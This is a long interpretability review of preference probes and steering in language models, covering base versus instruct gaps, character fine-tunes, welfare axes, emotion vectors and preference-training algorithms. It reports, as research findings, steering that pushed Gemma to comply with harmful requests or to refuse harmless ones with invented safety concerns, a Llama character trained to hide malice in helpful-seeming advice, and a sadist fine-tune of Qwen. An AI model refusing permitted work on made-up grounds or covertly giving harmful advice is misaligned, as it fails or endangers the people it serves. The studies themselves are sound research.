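Probing both models at the same token is difficult because adding chat markers before SFT can disrupt a model's output. When Ettinger and colleagues included the markers in midtraining data, the model began writing them into its answers. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 49 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With ordinary words in place of the markers, the score was 46, so they kept the markers out until SFT. A plain-text label such as "Answer:" after each task would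 allow both models to be probed at the same token without chat markers. If the gap shrank at that label, or when both probes used the average over the whole prompt, the original choice of tokens was partly responsible.

### The base probe reads only the content of the task

The same commenter objected that the original text-only baseline was too small to show what a description of the task could predict. Gilg replaced it with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which scored close to the base model and did well or badly on similar topics.

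The second finding is more useful for explaining the pattern. The embedding model can only use the text and what it learned in its own training about how texts differ. If it does poorly on the same topics as the base model, then most likely both represent what the task is about, which predicts Gemma's preferences less well in safety, mathematics and coding than in other domains. The larger gap there would then come from extra information in the instruct model rather than a weakness specific to the base model.

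For harmful requests, the model's own activations may have an advantage over outside models because Google's training taught the model to treat some requests differently even when their content is nearly the same, as with two questions about medicines. The advantage in mathematics is harder to explain. The model might prefer problems it can solve, but outside models predict its correctness in mathematics about as well as its own activations do, so the advantage probably doesn't come from knowledge of its own ability.

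Two predictors can score similarly without using the same information, because they may make their errors on different tasks. A direct check would predict the utilities from the embedding, then train probes on the residuals. If the instruct model's activations predict much of the residuals and the base model's predict none, the base probe relied on task content. If both predict some of the residuals, pretraining supplied information about the utilities beyond a description of the task.

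A probe on a strong embedding may pick up more than content. In a test by Gilg and colleagues, such a probe separated harmful from harmless tasks at the end of the user's message better than Gemma's preference direction did.

### Refusals make some utilities noisy

A model asked to choose between two harmful tasks may decline both. Gilg observed this in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The probe worked well overall, with a correlation of 0.915 on new tasks at its best layer, but did poorly on safety topics. The model refused in about 35% of cases involving harmful requests, 34% involving security and legal questions, and 26% involving attempts to manipulate it.

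The probe scored better on safety, mathematics and coding when Gilg left those topics out of the training set than when they were in it. Poor generalisation would produce the opposite result, since a probe should do best on topics it has trained on. Gilg's explanation is that refusals distort the estimated utilities, so training on those utilities teaches the probe errors.

If the distortion is random, it should make the gap smaller. Let ρ be the reliability of the measured utilities, meaning the share of their variance that reflects real differences between tasks. Random error lowers a correlation r to

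r′ = r√ρ.

Both probes predict the same utilities, so noise in those utilities lowers both correlations by the same factor. With ρ = 0.5, correlations of 0.82 and 0.63 fall to about 0.58 and 0.45, and the gap shrinks from 0.19 to 0.13. Such noise would reduce the measured gap on harmful requests, which makes the large gap Gilg found there harder to explain.

Refusals could still enlarge the gap if they follow a pattern. Suppose the utilities of harmful tasks largely reflect how likely the instruct model is to decline each one. Post-training taught the model when to decline, so its activations would carry this information and the base model's might not. The preference direction affects compliance in Gemma. When Gilg and colleagues added it to every token at 5% of the typical activation size, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made the model refuse some harmless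 requests, often with invented safety concerns.

Gemma also seems to refuse less often than GPT-OSS-120B in this kind of test. Gilg and colleagues report that Qwen-3.5-122B refused 12 to 20% of the time in their steering pilot, three to four times Gemma's usual rate, which puts Gemma at around 5%. That figure is for a mixture of tasks, and the rate could be higher for pairs of harmful tasks.

Refusals are rare in mathematics and coding, so the gaps there must have another cause. For the safety topics, one could refit the utilities without the refused trials and report how well repeated measurements agree within each topic. Gilg reports an agreement of 0.94 across all tasks together, but large differences between topics could keep that figure high even if the utilities of harmful requests were mostly noise. A second probe trained to predict only refusal would then show how much of the gap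 on the safety topics is due to refusals.

### Utilities vary less within a topic

The large difference in utility between, say, mathematics and harmful requests raises the correlation over all tasks. Within a single topic the utilities are closer together, so a probe with the same typical error has a lower correlation, an effect called range restriction.

Let r be the correlation over all tasks, and let u be the standard deviation of utilities within a topic divided by the standard deviation over all tasks. To keep the algebra simple, scale utilities and predictions so that each has a standard deviation of 1 over the whole set. A regression of the predictions on the utilities then has slope r and leaves a scatter with variance 1 − r². If the slope and the scatter are the same within the topic, the utilities there contribute r²u² to the variance of the predictions and the scatter still contributes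 1 − r². The correlation within the topic is therefore

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For the instruct probe with u = 0.4, the top is 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.328. The bottom is the square root of 0.328 + 0.108, or about 0.66, so the correlation falls to about 0.50. The same steps take the base probe from 0.63 to 0.31. Other values of u give:

| Spread within the topic (u) | Instruct probe | Base probe | Gap |
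|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

As the range of utilities narrows, the correlations fall steeply, but the gap between them barely changes until the range is very narrow, and then it shrinks. A low correlation within a topic is therefore weak evidence that the probe has failed there, and differences in spread are a poor explanation for unusually large gaps. Such differences could contribute a little if the ranges are moderately wide in safety, mathematics and coding and very narrow in the other topics.

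The calculation makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that 0.82 and 0.63 are correlations over all topics pooled together, which is how Gilg and colleagues compute the equivalent score in the later paper. The second is that the relation is linear, with the same slope and scatter in every topic. A probe that relies on recognising topics would violate the second assumption, because it would separate mathematics from harmful requests well but rank the tasks within each almost at random. If the base probe works this way, its correlations within topics would fall further than the formula predicts, and the gap would widen because of the probe's reliance on topic rather than because of the range.

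The standard deviation of the utilities in each topic would be enough to apply the formula to Gilg's actual results. Comparing the probes on pairs of tasks from each topic with similar differences in utility would make the formula unnecessary.

### Descriptions, or the values of a character

Gilg's two readings of the base model also lead to different explanations of why the gap is larger for these topics. If pretraining produces only descriptions, such as "this request would help someone commit fraud", post-training has to connect them to choices. It would form these connections most thoroughly on the topics where it rewards and penalises answers most, which would explain how the focus of post-training that Gilg remarks on could widen the gap.

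If the base model already represents what a character values, the gap may arise because it is representing the wrong character. A bare mathematics problem contains no sign that the reader is an assistant that likes mathematics. Much of the model's training text comes from people who would rather not do mathematics, and many of them would not recoil from a request for an abusive message. If so, the gap should be largest where the assistant's preferences differ most from those of ordinary writers, which could also explain Gilg's list.

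Some evidence suggests that models learn more than neutral descriptions during pretraining. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models already encode preference information, and uses linear probes to extend a small set of preference labels to new data for fine-tuning. However, these preferences are between answers, and a model can represent which answer people would prefer without representing which task an assistant would choose.

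Gilg and colleagues ran a better test on the instruct model by keeping the task fixed and changing the character. They used 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They wrote an answer fulfilling each request into the model's turn and read the preference probe at the end of it. Normally the harmful version scored 4.52 lower than the harmless one. With a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty, it scored 1.15 higher. A probe on the Qwen3 embedding of the same conversations moved in the same direction, from 3.23 lower to 1.01 lower, but did not reverse.

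If a base model's probe scores also reversed under the cruel character, it would be hard to argue that pretraining supplies only descriptions of tasks. If they moved only as far as the embedding's, that view would be more plausible. The test has limits even on instruct models, since the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank towards zero in both Gemma and Qwen-3.5-122B but didn't change sign. A reversal alone also doesn't prove that a model is evaluating tasks, because the embedding's scores reversed in a similar test on true and false statements when the prompt told the model to lie.

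A short biography would suit a base model better than instructions because it is ordinary text. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether the last sentence expressed a liking or a dislike for some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe score changed more for the task about that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks tested. Researchers could put the same biographies, or a description of a helpful and cautious assistant, before the tasks given to the base model. If the assistant description closed much of the gap on safety and mathematics, the base model already had most of the information and was missing only the assistant's character.

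### The gap may depend on the model family

These explanations all assume that Gemma's pattern is typical, but an experiment on constitutional law suggests that base-instruct gaps can vary widely between model families. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how far the decisions in 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases rested on each of five principles, such as free expression and due process. The researcher then gave the facts of each case and a question about how the court should rule to base and instruct models from several families, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and fit ridge regressions to predict the scores from the activation at the last token.

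In most families, only the instruct model's activations predicted the principles. The gap between instruct and base models was largest for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 27B. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the base model did better than the instruct model. To check whether the results were due to chance, the researcher shuffled the scores between cases and refitted the regressions. The instruct models beat the shuffled versions more than 99% of the time in every family except Qwen 2.5 32B, but the base models did not do so consistently.

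With only 49 cases and thousands of coordinates per activation, the size of any single gap is uncertain, and the negative gap may be noise. The prompt also asked a question and listed the five principles, a format that favours models trained to follow instructions. The comparison uses the same prompt and position for both models in each pair, which avoids the mismatch in Gilg's comparison, but an instruct model may still be better at gathering information at the end of a question.

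The result is some evidence against the idea that gaps appear mainly where post-training has the most data. Neither Tulu 3 nor Olmo 3 lists law as a separate domain, yet most of the instruct models improved on it. General practice at answering questions may make many abstract properties easier to read from a model's representations, and the domains of the training data may determine only part of the pattern. If so, a base model that has already seen many instructions, as Olmo 3's did in midtraining, would have less to gain, which could partly explain the differences between model families.

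### Predicting each model's preferences from the other's activations

The commenter who questioned the baseline also proposed a way to separate a model that represents tasks better from one that has access to its own preferences. Take two models, A and B, measure the choices of both, and train four probes, so that each model's activations predict both its own preferences and the other's. These invented correlations show two possible outcomes:

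| Activations → preferences | A represents all tasks better | Each model has information about its own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| A → B | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| B → A | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| B → B | 0.70 | 0.85 |

In both cases, A's activations predict A's preferences better than B's activations do, and the comparison between Gemma's base and instruct models can show only this. A's activations also predict B's preferences better if A merely represents tasks better, whereas B's activations do if each model has information about its own preferences. Adding the two own-model correlations and subtracting the two cross-model correlations gives 0 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

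The base model can't serve as B because it doesn't make choices in the required format. Two instruct models made from the same base model could be compared instead, such as Tulu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They share their pretraining, so if each had an advantage on its own preferences, that advantage would have to come from post-training. Computing the advantage separately for each topic would show whether it is largest in safety, mathematics and coding.

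Gilg planned to try a version of the test and noted that the main difficulty is that models tend to have similar preferences. If A and B make similar choices, a probe that predicts one model's choices will also predict the other's, and all four correlations will be close regardless of what the models represent. The test therefore needs a pair of models that disagree often enough within each topic. Such a pair may be hardest to find for harmful requests, which most instruct models avoid.

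## Preference directions after character fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

An instruct model fine-tuned into a new character shares almost all its training with the original model but makes different choices. If fine-tuning reuses the model's existing preference direction for the new character's likes and dislikes, a probe trained on the original model should predict the new character's choices. If fine-tuning creates a separate direction, that probe should fail, while one trained on the fine-tuned model should succeed.

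### Characters made from Llama 3.1 8B

Gilg and colleagues ran this test on characters that another team had made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by training small sets of additional weights. Ten had traits such as sarcasm, remorse or impulsiveness, and an eleventh had learned to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice. The added weights produce each character without a prompt describing it. Gilg and colleagues measured each character's utilities on 1,000 tasks, trained a probe on the original instruct model alone, and applied it unchanged to the characters' activations.

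A high correlation between a probe's predictions and a character's utilities is weak evidence by itself that the probe tracks the character's preferences. A sarcastic assistant probably still likes most of the tasks that the ordinary one likes, so a probe that always predicted the ordinary model's utilities would do fairly well. The baseline is therefore the correlation between the two models' utilities. If a probe's predictions correlate with the ordinary model's utilities at 0.86 and its errors are unrelated to the character's utilities, its predictions should correlate with the character's utilities at 0.86 times the baseline. For a baseline of 0.50, that is 0.43. A correlation well above 0.43 would suggest that the probe's output has changed with the character.

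The probe beat the baseline for all 11 characters. The gain was largest for the misaligned character, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the ordinary model's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions.

Small gains over this baseline are weaker evidence than they look. Random error in the utilities lowers the baseline, and a probe fitted to many tasks averages out some of that error. If the ordinary model's utilities had a reliability of 0.8, removing all their random error would raise a correlation from 0.50 to 0.56, even without the character's activations. Gilg and colleagues also chose the best of five layers for each character, an advantage the baseline doesn't have.

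Neither problem explains the misaligned character's result, because removing noise from a negative correlation makes it more negative. The result is good evidence that some of the old direction survived and now correlates with different preferences. But with a correlation of 0.25, the old probe accounts for only about 6% of the variation in this character's utilities. A tighter control would run the same probe on the ordinary model's activations and correlate those scores with the character's utilities. If the correlation were higher with the character's own activations, the increase would have to come from the fine-tuning.

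### The same test with prompted characters

Gilg and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, using prompts instead of fine-tuning. Six prompts described a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has subjective experience, and a man who enjoys cruelty. The default assistant was the seventh character. They trained a probe on each character and tested it on the other six, which gave 42 train-test pairs. The probes beat the baseline in all 42, with correlations typically between 0.4 and 0.7. For the cruel character, the baseline was −0.15 and the probe correlation was 0.24, nearly the same as for the misaligned Llama.

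Steering with the assistant's preference direction gave stronger evidence that the characters share it. Steering moved the average rate at which the six prompted characters chose the steered task from about 5% to about 95%. It could also make the cruel character pick a helpful task, which counts against the idea that the direction only makes the model follow its prompt more closely.

Yet a transferred probe remains strongly biased towards the character it was trained on. Across pairs of prompted characters, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of that character and at only 0.43 with those of the character whose activations it was given. The probes' weights had an average cosine of just 0.09 across characters, though Gilg and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a shared representation. Results from training on several characters at once support their point. With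 the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on a new character rose from 0.49 for probes trained on one character to 0.71 for probes trained on four. A probe trained on one character apparently uses both a component shared across characters and cues that work only for that character, and more varied training data reduces the weight on those cues.

### A sadist made from Qwen

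Gilg and colleagues got a very different result when they fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to act as a sadist. They used 1,485 examples, half sadistic responses and half misaligned answers about medicine and finance, included to keep the model coherent. Only half of the sadistic examples contained a prompt describing the character, so that the model would learn to be sadistic without one. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs and refused in 4% of cases. Its scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed within about a point of the original's.

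| Probe trained on | Tested on | Correlation between utilities | Correlation of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, assistant | Cruel character, by prompt | −0.15 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | Misaligned character, by fine-tuning | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, assistant | Sadist, by fine-tuning and prompt | not given | −0.10 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, sadist | Assistant | not given | 0.05 |
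| Qwen-3.5-122B, sadist | Sadist | 1 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B, assistant | Assistant | 1 | 0.94 |

A probe trained on either model predicts that model's preferences well, but its transfer to the other model is close to zero. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning installed a preference structure at least partly distinct from the assistant's.

The missing baseline makes that conclusion less secure. The sadist ranks topics in nearly the reverse order of the assistant, with harmful requests near the top and mathematics at the bottom, so their utilities may be strongly anti-correlated. If the correlation were −0.5, a probe that still predicted the assistant's preferences would score about −0.47, and a score of −0.10 would mean that the probe's output had shifted a long way towards the sadist's preferences. If the correlation were −0.1, the same score would mean that the output hadn't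 shifted.

The comparison with Llama also involves several differences at once. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may represent different characters' preferences along shared directions, while larger models use separate ones. Most of the Llama characters are variations on a helpful assistant, whereas the sadist is close to the opposite. The sadist's character is in the weights, but the researchers also used a sadistic prompt when they measured its utilities and recorded its activations.

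Fine-tuning may not have caused the failure. The range of 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted characters comes from Gemma, not Qwen, and in Gilg's first report the assistant's probe scored −0.16 on a sadist created in Gemma by a prompt alone. Giving the sadistic prompt to the original Qwen would show how much the fine-tuning adds, and fine-tuning Llama on the same 1,485 examples would show how much depends on the model. A third experiment would train a new probe on the original Qwen's activations to predict the sadist's utilities. If it also reached about 0.71, the fine-tuning would have changed which features of a task the model favours without making those features easier to read from its activations.

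### Reward and punishment in a maze of emoji

Models already have many associations with harmful requests before fine-tuning, which makes it hard to tell what the training contributed. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to avoid such associations. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze of emoji, choosing one of four directions at each step. The rewards depended on emoji of office supplies, which have no obvious good or bad associations. A triangular ruler earned a reward, a card index brought a punishment and a receipt was neutral.

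After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile and computed two vectors:

v_reward = a_reward − ½(a_punish + a_neutral)

v_punish = a_punish − ½(a_reward + a_neutral)

The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Some of that opposition comes from how they were constructed, since the cosine between them would already be −0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart. Han and colleagues therefore tried subtracting only the neutral average, in which case equally spaced averages would give a cosine of +0.5. The vectors still pointed in opposite directions, so the opposition is a real feature of the activations.

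The researchers then tested the vectors on material unrelated to the maze. When they projected the punishment vector onto the model's vocabulary, it promoted words for failure and impossibility. It also aligned with directions for negative emotions. Steering with it made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more, express more doubt and repeatedly abandon lines of reasoning. Steering with the reward vector had roughly the opposite effects. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, activations lay further towards the reward vector when the model's answer was correct. This held even among answers given with similar confidence, so the vectors track more than the model's confidence.

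Han and colleagues call the line between the two vectors a "functional welfare axis", meaning a representation of how well or badly things are going for the system's goals. They define it by its effects on behaviour and do not claim that the model experiences anything.

One experiment tested whether maze training had created the axis by adding vectors from a trained model to the same model as it was before that training. The vectors also affected self-description, doubt, refusal and backtracking in the earlier model, even when it had only been through pretraining. But vectors computed from the model's own moves in the maze before training showed little emotional structure. The direction therefore existed before the maze training, which linked particular tiles to it. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji gave the same results, as did changing the model family or the reinforcement-learning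 algorithm.

The experiment provides less evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that the effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning, so a model can learn the connection by imitating good moves, without receiving a reward. This suggests the more modest interpretation that pretraining provides a general representation of mistakes and successes, which any training that teaches the right move then uses. Steering can't easily distinguish such a representation from an estimate of the model's own welfare, because a vector that promotes words for failure would probably make any text gloomier.

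The axis may also differ from a preference between tasks. Han and colleagues checked informally whether trained models liked the rewarded emoji outside the maze and found no clear sign that they did.

### Preference training moves words along an existing axis

A similar direction can be found without further training. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-8B conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Using a paragraph written just after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activation before the point where the text satisfied the rule from the average after it. The resulting direction separated these two parts of a paragraph with an AUC above 0.95 on rules that had not been used to build it. In mathematics problems, activation along the direction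 was lower when the model doubted its answer, and steering towards the low end made the model backtrack more.

With the axis fixed, Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to pick one particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The preferred word had the highest value on the axis in 21% of trials before training, about chance level, and in 36% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the preferred word's value also rose about 25 times as much as that of control words. When the researchers asked these models to use the word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value.

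This is direct evidence that preference training can place new content on an existing direction. The evidence is limited, because the preferred word still didn't have the highest value in almost two-thirds of trials, even though the training had targeted that one choice. The value axis probably has more to do with the model's confidence in what it is already writing. It doesn't seem to measure an option's appeal, because raising a word's value in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often, whereas steering Gemma's preference direction on a task's tokens had a very large effect.

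Post-training still changes which prompts score highly. Jiang and colleagues tested 55,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They found that narrowly specified requests, such as extracting a figure from a passage, scored high, while politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, scored low. The base model did not show these trends.

Supervised fine-tuning had an even narrower effect. Training on short mathematics problems or multiple-choice science questions raised the value of correct answers to new questions from the same benchmark, but not to the harder problems in MATH-500. A general increase in confidence would have raised the value of those answers too. But the researchers measured the value of each benchmark's reference answers, so some of the rise may come from the model's familiarity with how those answers are written.

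Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training when Jiang and colleagues built the axis, and they leave open which training stage produced it. The maze experiment suggests it was pretraining, if the two axes are related.

A direction that exists in the base model may affect behavior only after further training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues computed a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations. Adding it made the reasoning model trained from that base backtrack, but did not make the base model do so. Fine-tuning had apparently changed how later layers respond to the direction. A probe would miss this change if the direction carried the same information in both models.

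### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

Anthropic's study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the model before and after post-training by applying the same set of emotion vectors to both versions. Claude's weights are not public, but the method works on any open model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied it to Google's Gemma 2 27B before any post-training. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions. Each emotion's vector was the average activation on its stories minus the average across all stories.

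The base model already arranged emotions from unpleasant to pleasant. The main axis of variation among its emotion vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Vectors built from token embeddings alone reached 0.48, so much of this structure comes from which words appear in which stories.

A follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), added the instruct model and two smaller pairs, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Both models in each pair read identical text without chat markers, so differences in the probed token can't explain the results. Post-training raised the correlation with pleasantness in all three pairs, by 0.056 on average, well below the strict threshold of 0.15 that Hollowell had set in advance for a meaningful change. A later analysis suggested that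 the small rise is real.

Hollowell measured the cosine similarity between the instruct model's emotion vectors and both models' activations on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues to see which emotions became more active. In the 27B pair, the emotions that fell most included nostalgic, regretful, remorseful, guilty and sympathetic. Those that rose most included resigned, docile, indifferent, nervous and anxious.

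The changes in these lists are tiny, so they are weak evidence of a personality. Across the 171 emotions, the average cosines before and after post-training correlated at 0.9987, and the typical shift in the last third of the layers was about 0.015. The pattern also did not replicate in other models. The 27B model's shifts correlated at 0.23 and 0.17 with those of the two smaller models, and were at most weakly related to the shifts Anthropic reported for Claude.

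Guilt and regret are a partial exception. Hollowell also measured how far each emotion's vector moved relative to the others, and "regretful" and "guilty" were among the six that moved furthest at every model size. One explanation is that post-training particularly affects moral emotions directed at oneself. A test of this explanation found no clear effect, but it included only seven such emotions and could have missed a large effect.

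In Claude, post-training changed the emotion representations more in the middle and late layers than in the early ones. The relations between Gemma's emotion vectors also changed more with depth, but in the 27B model the increase in the last third of the layers came entirely from the final two. Excluding those two, the late layers changed less than the early ones.

Behavioural experiments are another reason to expect different shifts in different models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) had base and instruct models continue the same partly written answers to impossible puzzles and other questions. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. From a neutral opening, the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared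 with 2% for its base model and none for the instruct versions of Qwen and Olmo.

The higher scores for "anxious" and "resigned" in Gemma 2 are not good evidence of the cause, since they come from an older model reading calm conversations. However, DPO on only 280 pairs of answers cut Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Soligo and colleagues found that signs of negative emotion in the activations also fell, so it is unlikely that the model had only learned to avoid emotional words. But if the detector was built before the DPO training and not updated, a lower reading could also mean that the direction for frustration had rotated.

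## Six preference-training algorithms and the separation of preferred from rejected answers

The task-preference probes on Gemma 3 27B predicted the model's own choices, whereas answer-preference probes predict someone else's judgement of two answers. Preference training also learns from such judgements, so it might make preferred and rejected answers easier to tell apart in the activations.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that the separation of preferred from rejected answers depends on the algorithm. They trained three small models with six algorithms and fitted probes before and after training. If they are right, the choice of algorithm could contribute to differences between domains, because developers don't train every domain in the same way, as Olmo 3's training data shows.

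The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with data from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts that each have several answers rated by GPT-4. The versions of UltraFeedback in this study rank answers by their average rating for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, according to Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*.

### What each algorithm rewards

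Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. The language model writes an answer y to a prompt x, and training maximises

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. This rewards high-scoring answers, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities.

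Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to each prompt, four in this study, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the average is 0.5, training makes an answer that scores 0.8 more likely and one that scores 0.2 less likely.

DPO works on pairs of answers and measures the probabilities of the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ against the frozen copy. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) gives the loss for one pair as

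−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ),

where σ is the logistic function. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626.

*GPO* (2025) describes simple preference optimization (SimPO) as a modification of DPO's loss. SimPO drops the frozen copy of the model and compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token, so an answer's length matters less. The preferred answer's average also has to be higher than the rejected answer's by a set margin.

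Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists as its distinguishing feature. ORPO rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability p and higher odds, p/(1 − p), than the rejected answer. It doesn't use a frozen copy of the model either.

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers, each labeled good or bad. It uses a model of how people value gains and losses to make good answers more likely, and bad ones less likely, than they are under the frozen copy. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, so developers can give bad answers more weight.

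DPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO train a model on answers collected in advance, so what the model learns depends on the quality and coverage of those answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this dependence for DPO. PPO and GRPO train the model on answers it writes during training.

### From a pair of answers to a probe score

Sinha and colleagues sampled 10,000 pairs for each probe. They ran the model on the prompt with the preferred answer, then on the prompt with the rejected answer, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each. (Their appendix calls this the final prompt token, but both answers follow the same prompt, so at the end of the prompt itself the activations would be identical.) At each layer, they took the difference:

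Δx = x_preferred − x_rejected.

All these differences have the same label, so a classifier could score perfectly by always giving that label. The researchers therefore added a negated copy of each difference, labelled Δx as 1 and −Δx as 0, and fitted a logistic regression to both. Since w · Δx equals w · x_preferred − w · x_rejected, the probe in effect scores each answer and picks the higher one.

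They repeated this at every layer with five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and rotates until every fifth has been tested. The table gives the probe's accuracy at the best layer and the model's average score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions in eight domains, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Training | SmolLM3 3B: probe | MT-Bench | Llama 3.2 3B: probe | MT-Bench | Qwen3 4B: probe | MT-Bench |
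|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 76.6% | 4.84 | 84.4% | 6.33 | 89.0% | 7.35 |
| PPO | 76.6% | 4.94 | 84.7% | 6.23 | 89.0% | 7.37 |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 4.59 | 84.6% | 6.62 | 89.1% | 7.33 |
| DPO | 76.7% | 4.70 | 80.3% | 6.45 | 84.7% | 7.39 |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 4.70 | 78.6% | 2.12 | 85.4% | 5.41 |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 4.69 | 94.6% | 6.36 | 94.8% | 7.35 |
| KTO | 92.2% | 4.70 | 95.8% | 6.31 | 97.0% | 7.28 |

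KTO raised the probe's accuracy by 8 to 16 points and GRPO by 5 to 10. PPO and SimPO changed it by at most 0.3 points. DPO and ORPO lowered it by about 4 to 6 points on Llama and Qwen but had no real effect on SmolLM3. AUC followed the same pattern, with KTO at 0.97 to 0.99.

These changes have little to do with how well the models answer questions. KTO raised probe accuracy substantially but slightly lowered the average MT-Bench score on all three models. On Llama, SimPO produced the best MT-Bench score but left probe accuracy almost unchanged.

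### Shared features that rotate or weaken

To find out what had changed inside the models, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features that together reconstruct the activations of two models, here the instruct model before and after the extra training. Each feature has one vector for each model. The angle between the two vectors measures how far the feature has rotated, and the ratio

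ρ = ‖vector after‖ / (‖vector before‖ + ‖vector after‖)

measures whether it has become weaker or stronger. Vectors of equal length give ρ = 0.5. If a vector shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8, ρ is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. A value near 0 or 1 means that the feature exists in only one of the models.

Most features survived training with every algorithm. After DPO, many of the shared features had rotated, and Sinha and colleagues argue that this moved them away from the directions that had encoded preferences. After ORPO, many had weakened. KTO shared about as many features as ORPO, but the researchers call its sharing "constructive" because the probe's score improved, so that label can't explain the improvement.

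A rotation shared by all features can't explain why the probes got worse after DPO, because the researchers fitted a new probe to each trained model. Weakening every feature by the same factor also leaves the two groups of answers just as separable. For accuracy to fall, the preference features would have to weaken more than the others, or rotate into directions where unrelated variation obscures them. The crosscoder analysis doesn't test either possibility.

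The feature counts are also hard to compare between algorithms. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, a feature counted as specific to the trained model if ρ was above 0.5. A feature whose vector grew by 2% would pass, even though both models clearly have it. For the other crosscoder, ORPO on Llama, the threshold was 0.78, which requires a vector about 3.6 times as long as the original. Each crosscoder also covered the layers around its own model's best probe layer, which were layers 10 to 12 for PPO on Llama and layers 24 to 26 for ORPO on Llama. Four of the six Llama crosscoders missed the researchers' target of explaining more than 75% of the variance in both models. The PPO and SimPO crosscoders missed it by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the KTO and ORPO crosscoders explained only 71% and 69% of the variance in the original model.

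Sinha and colleagues found further signs of weakening with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features for a single model. They followed one feature in each model family, selected largely for its high average activation. This feature became much less active after ORPO in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM3. A feature chosen this way may have little to do with preferences. They also report a dictionary of 4,096 features but number the three features 6,910, 10,154 and 15,132, which is inconsistent.

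### Other possible causes of the differences

Sinha and colleagues call their starting models "base" models, but all three are instruct models that had already gone through post-training. The study therefore measures the effect of additional preference training and can't show how base and instruct models differ. If earlier training had already separated good answers from bad ones, PPO or SimPO may have had little left to add.

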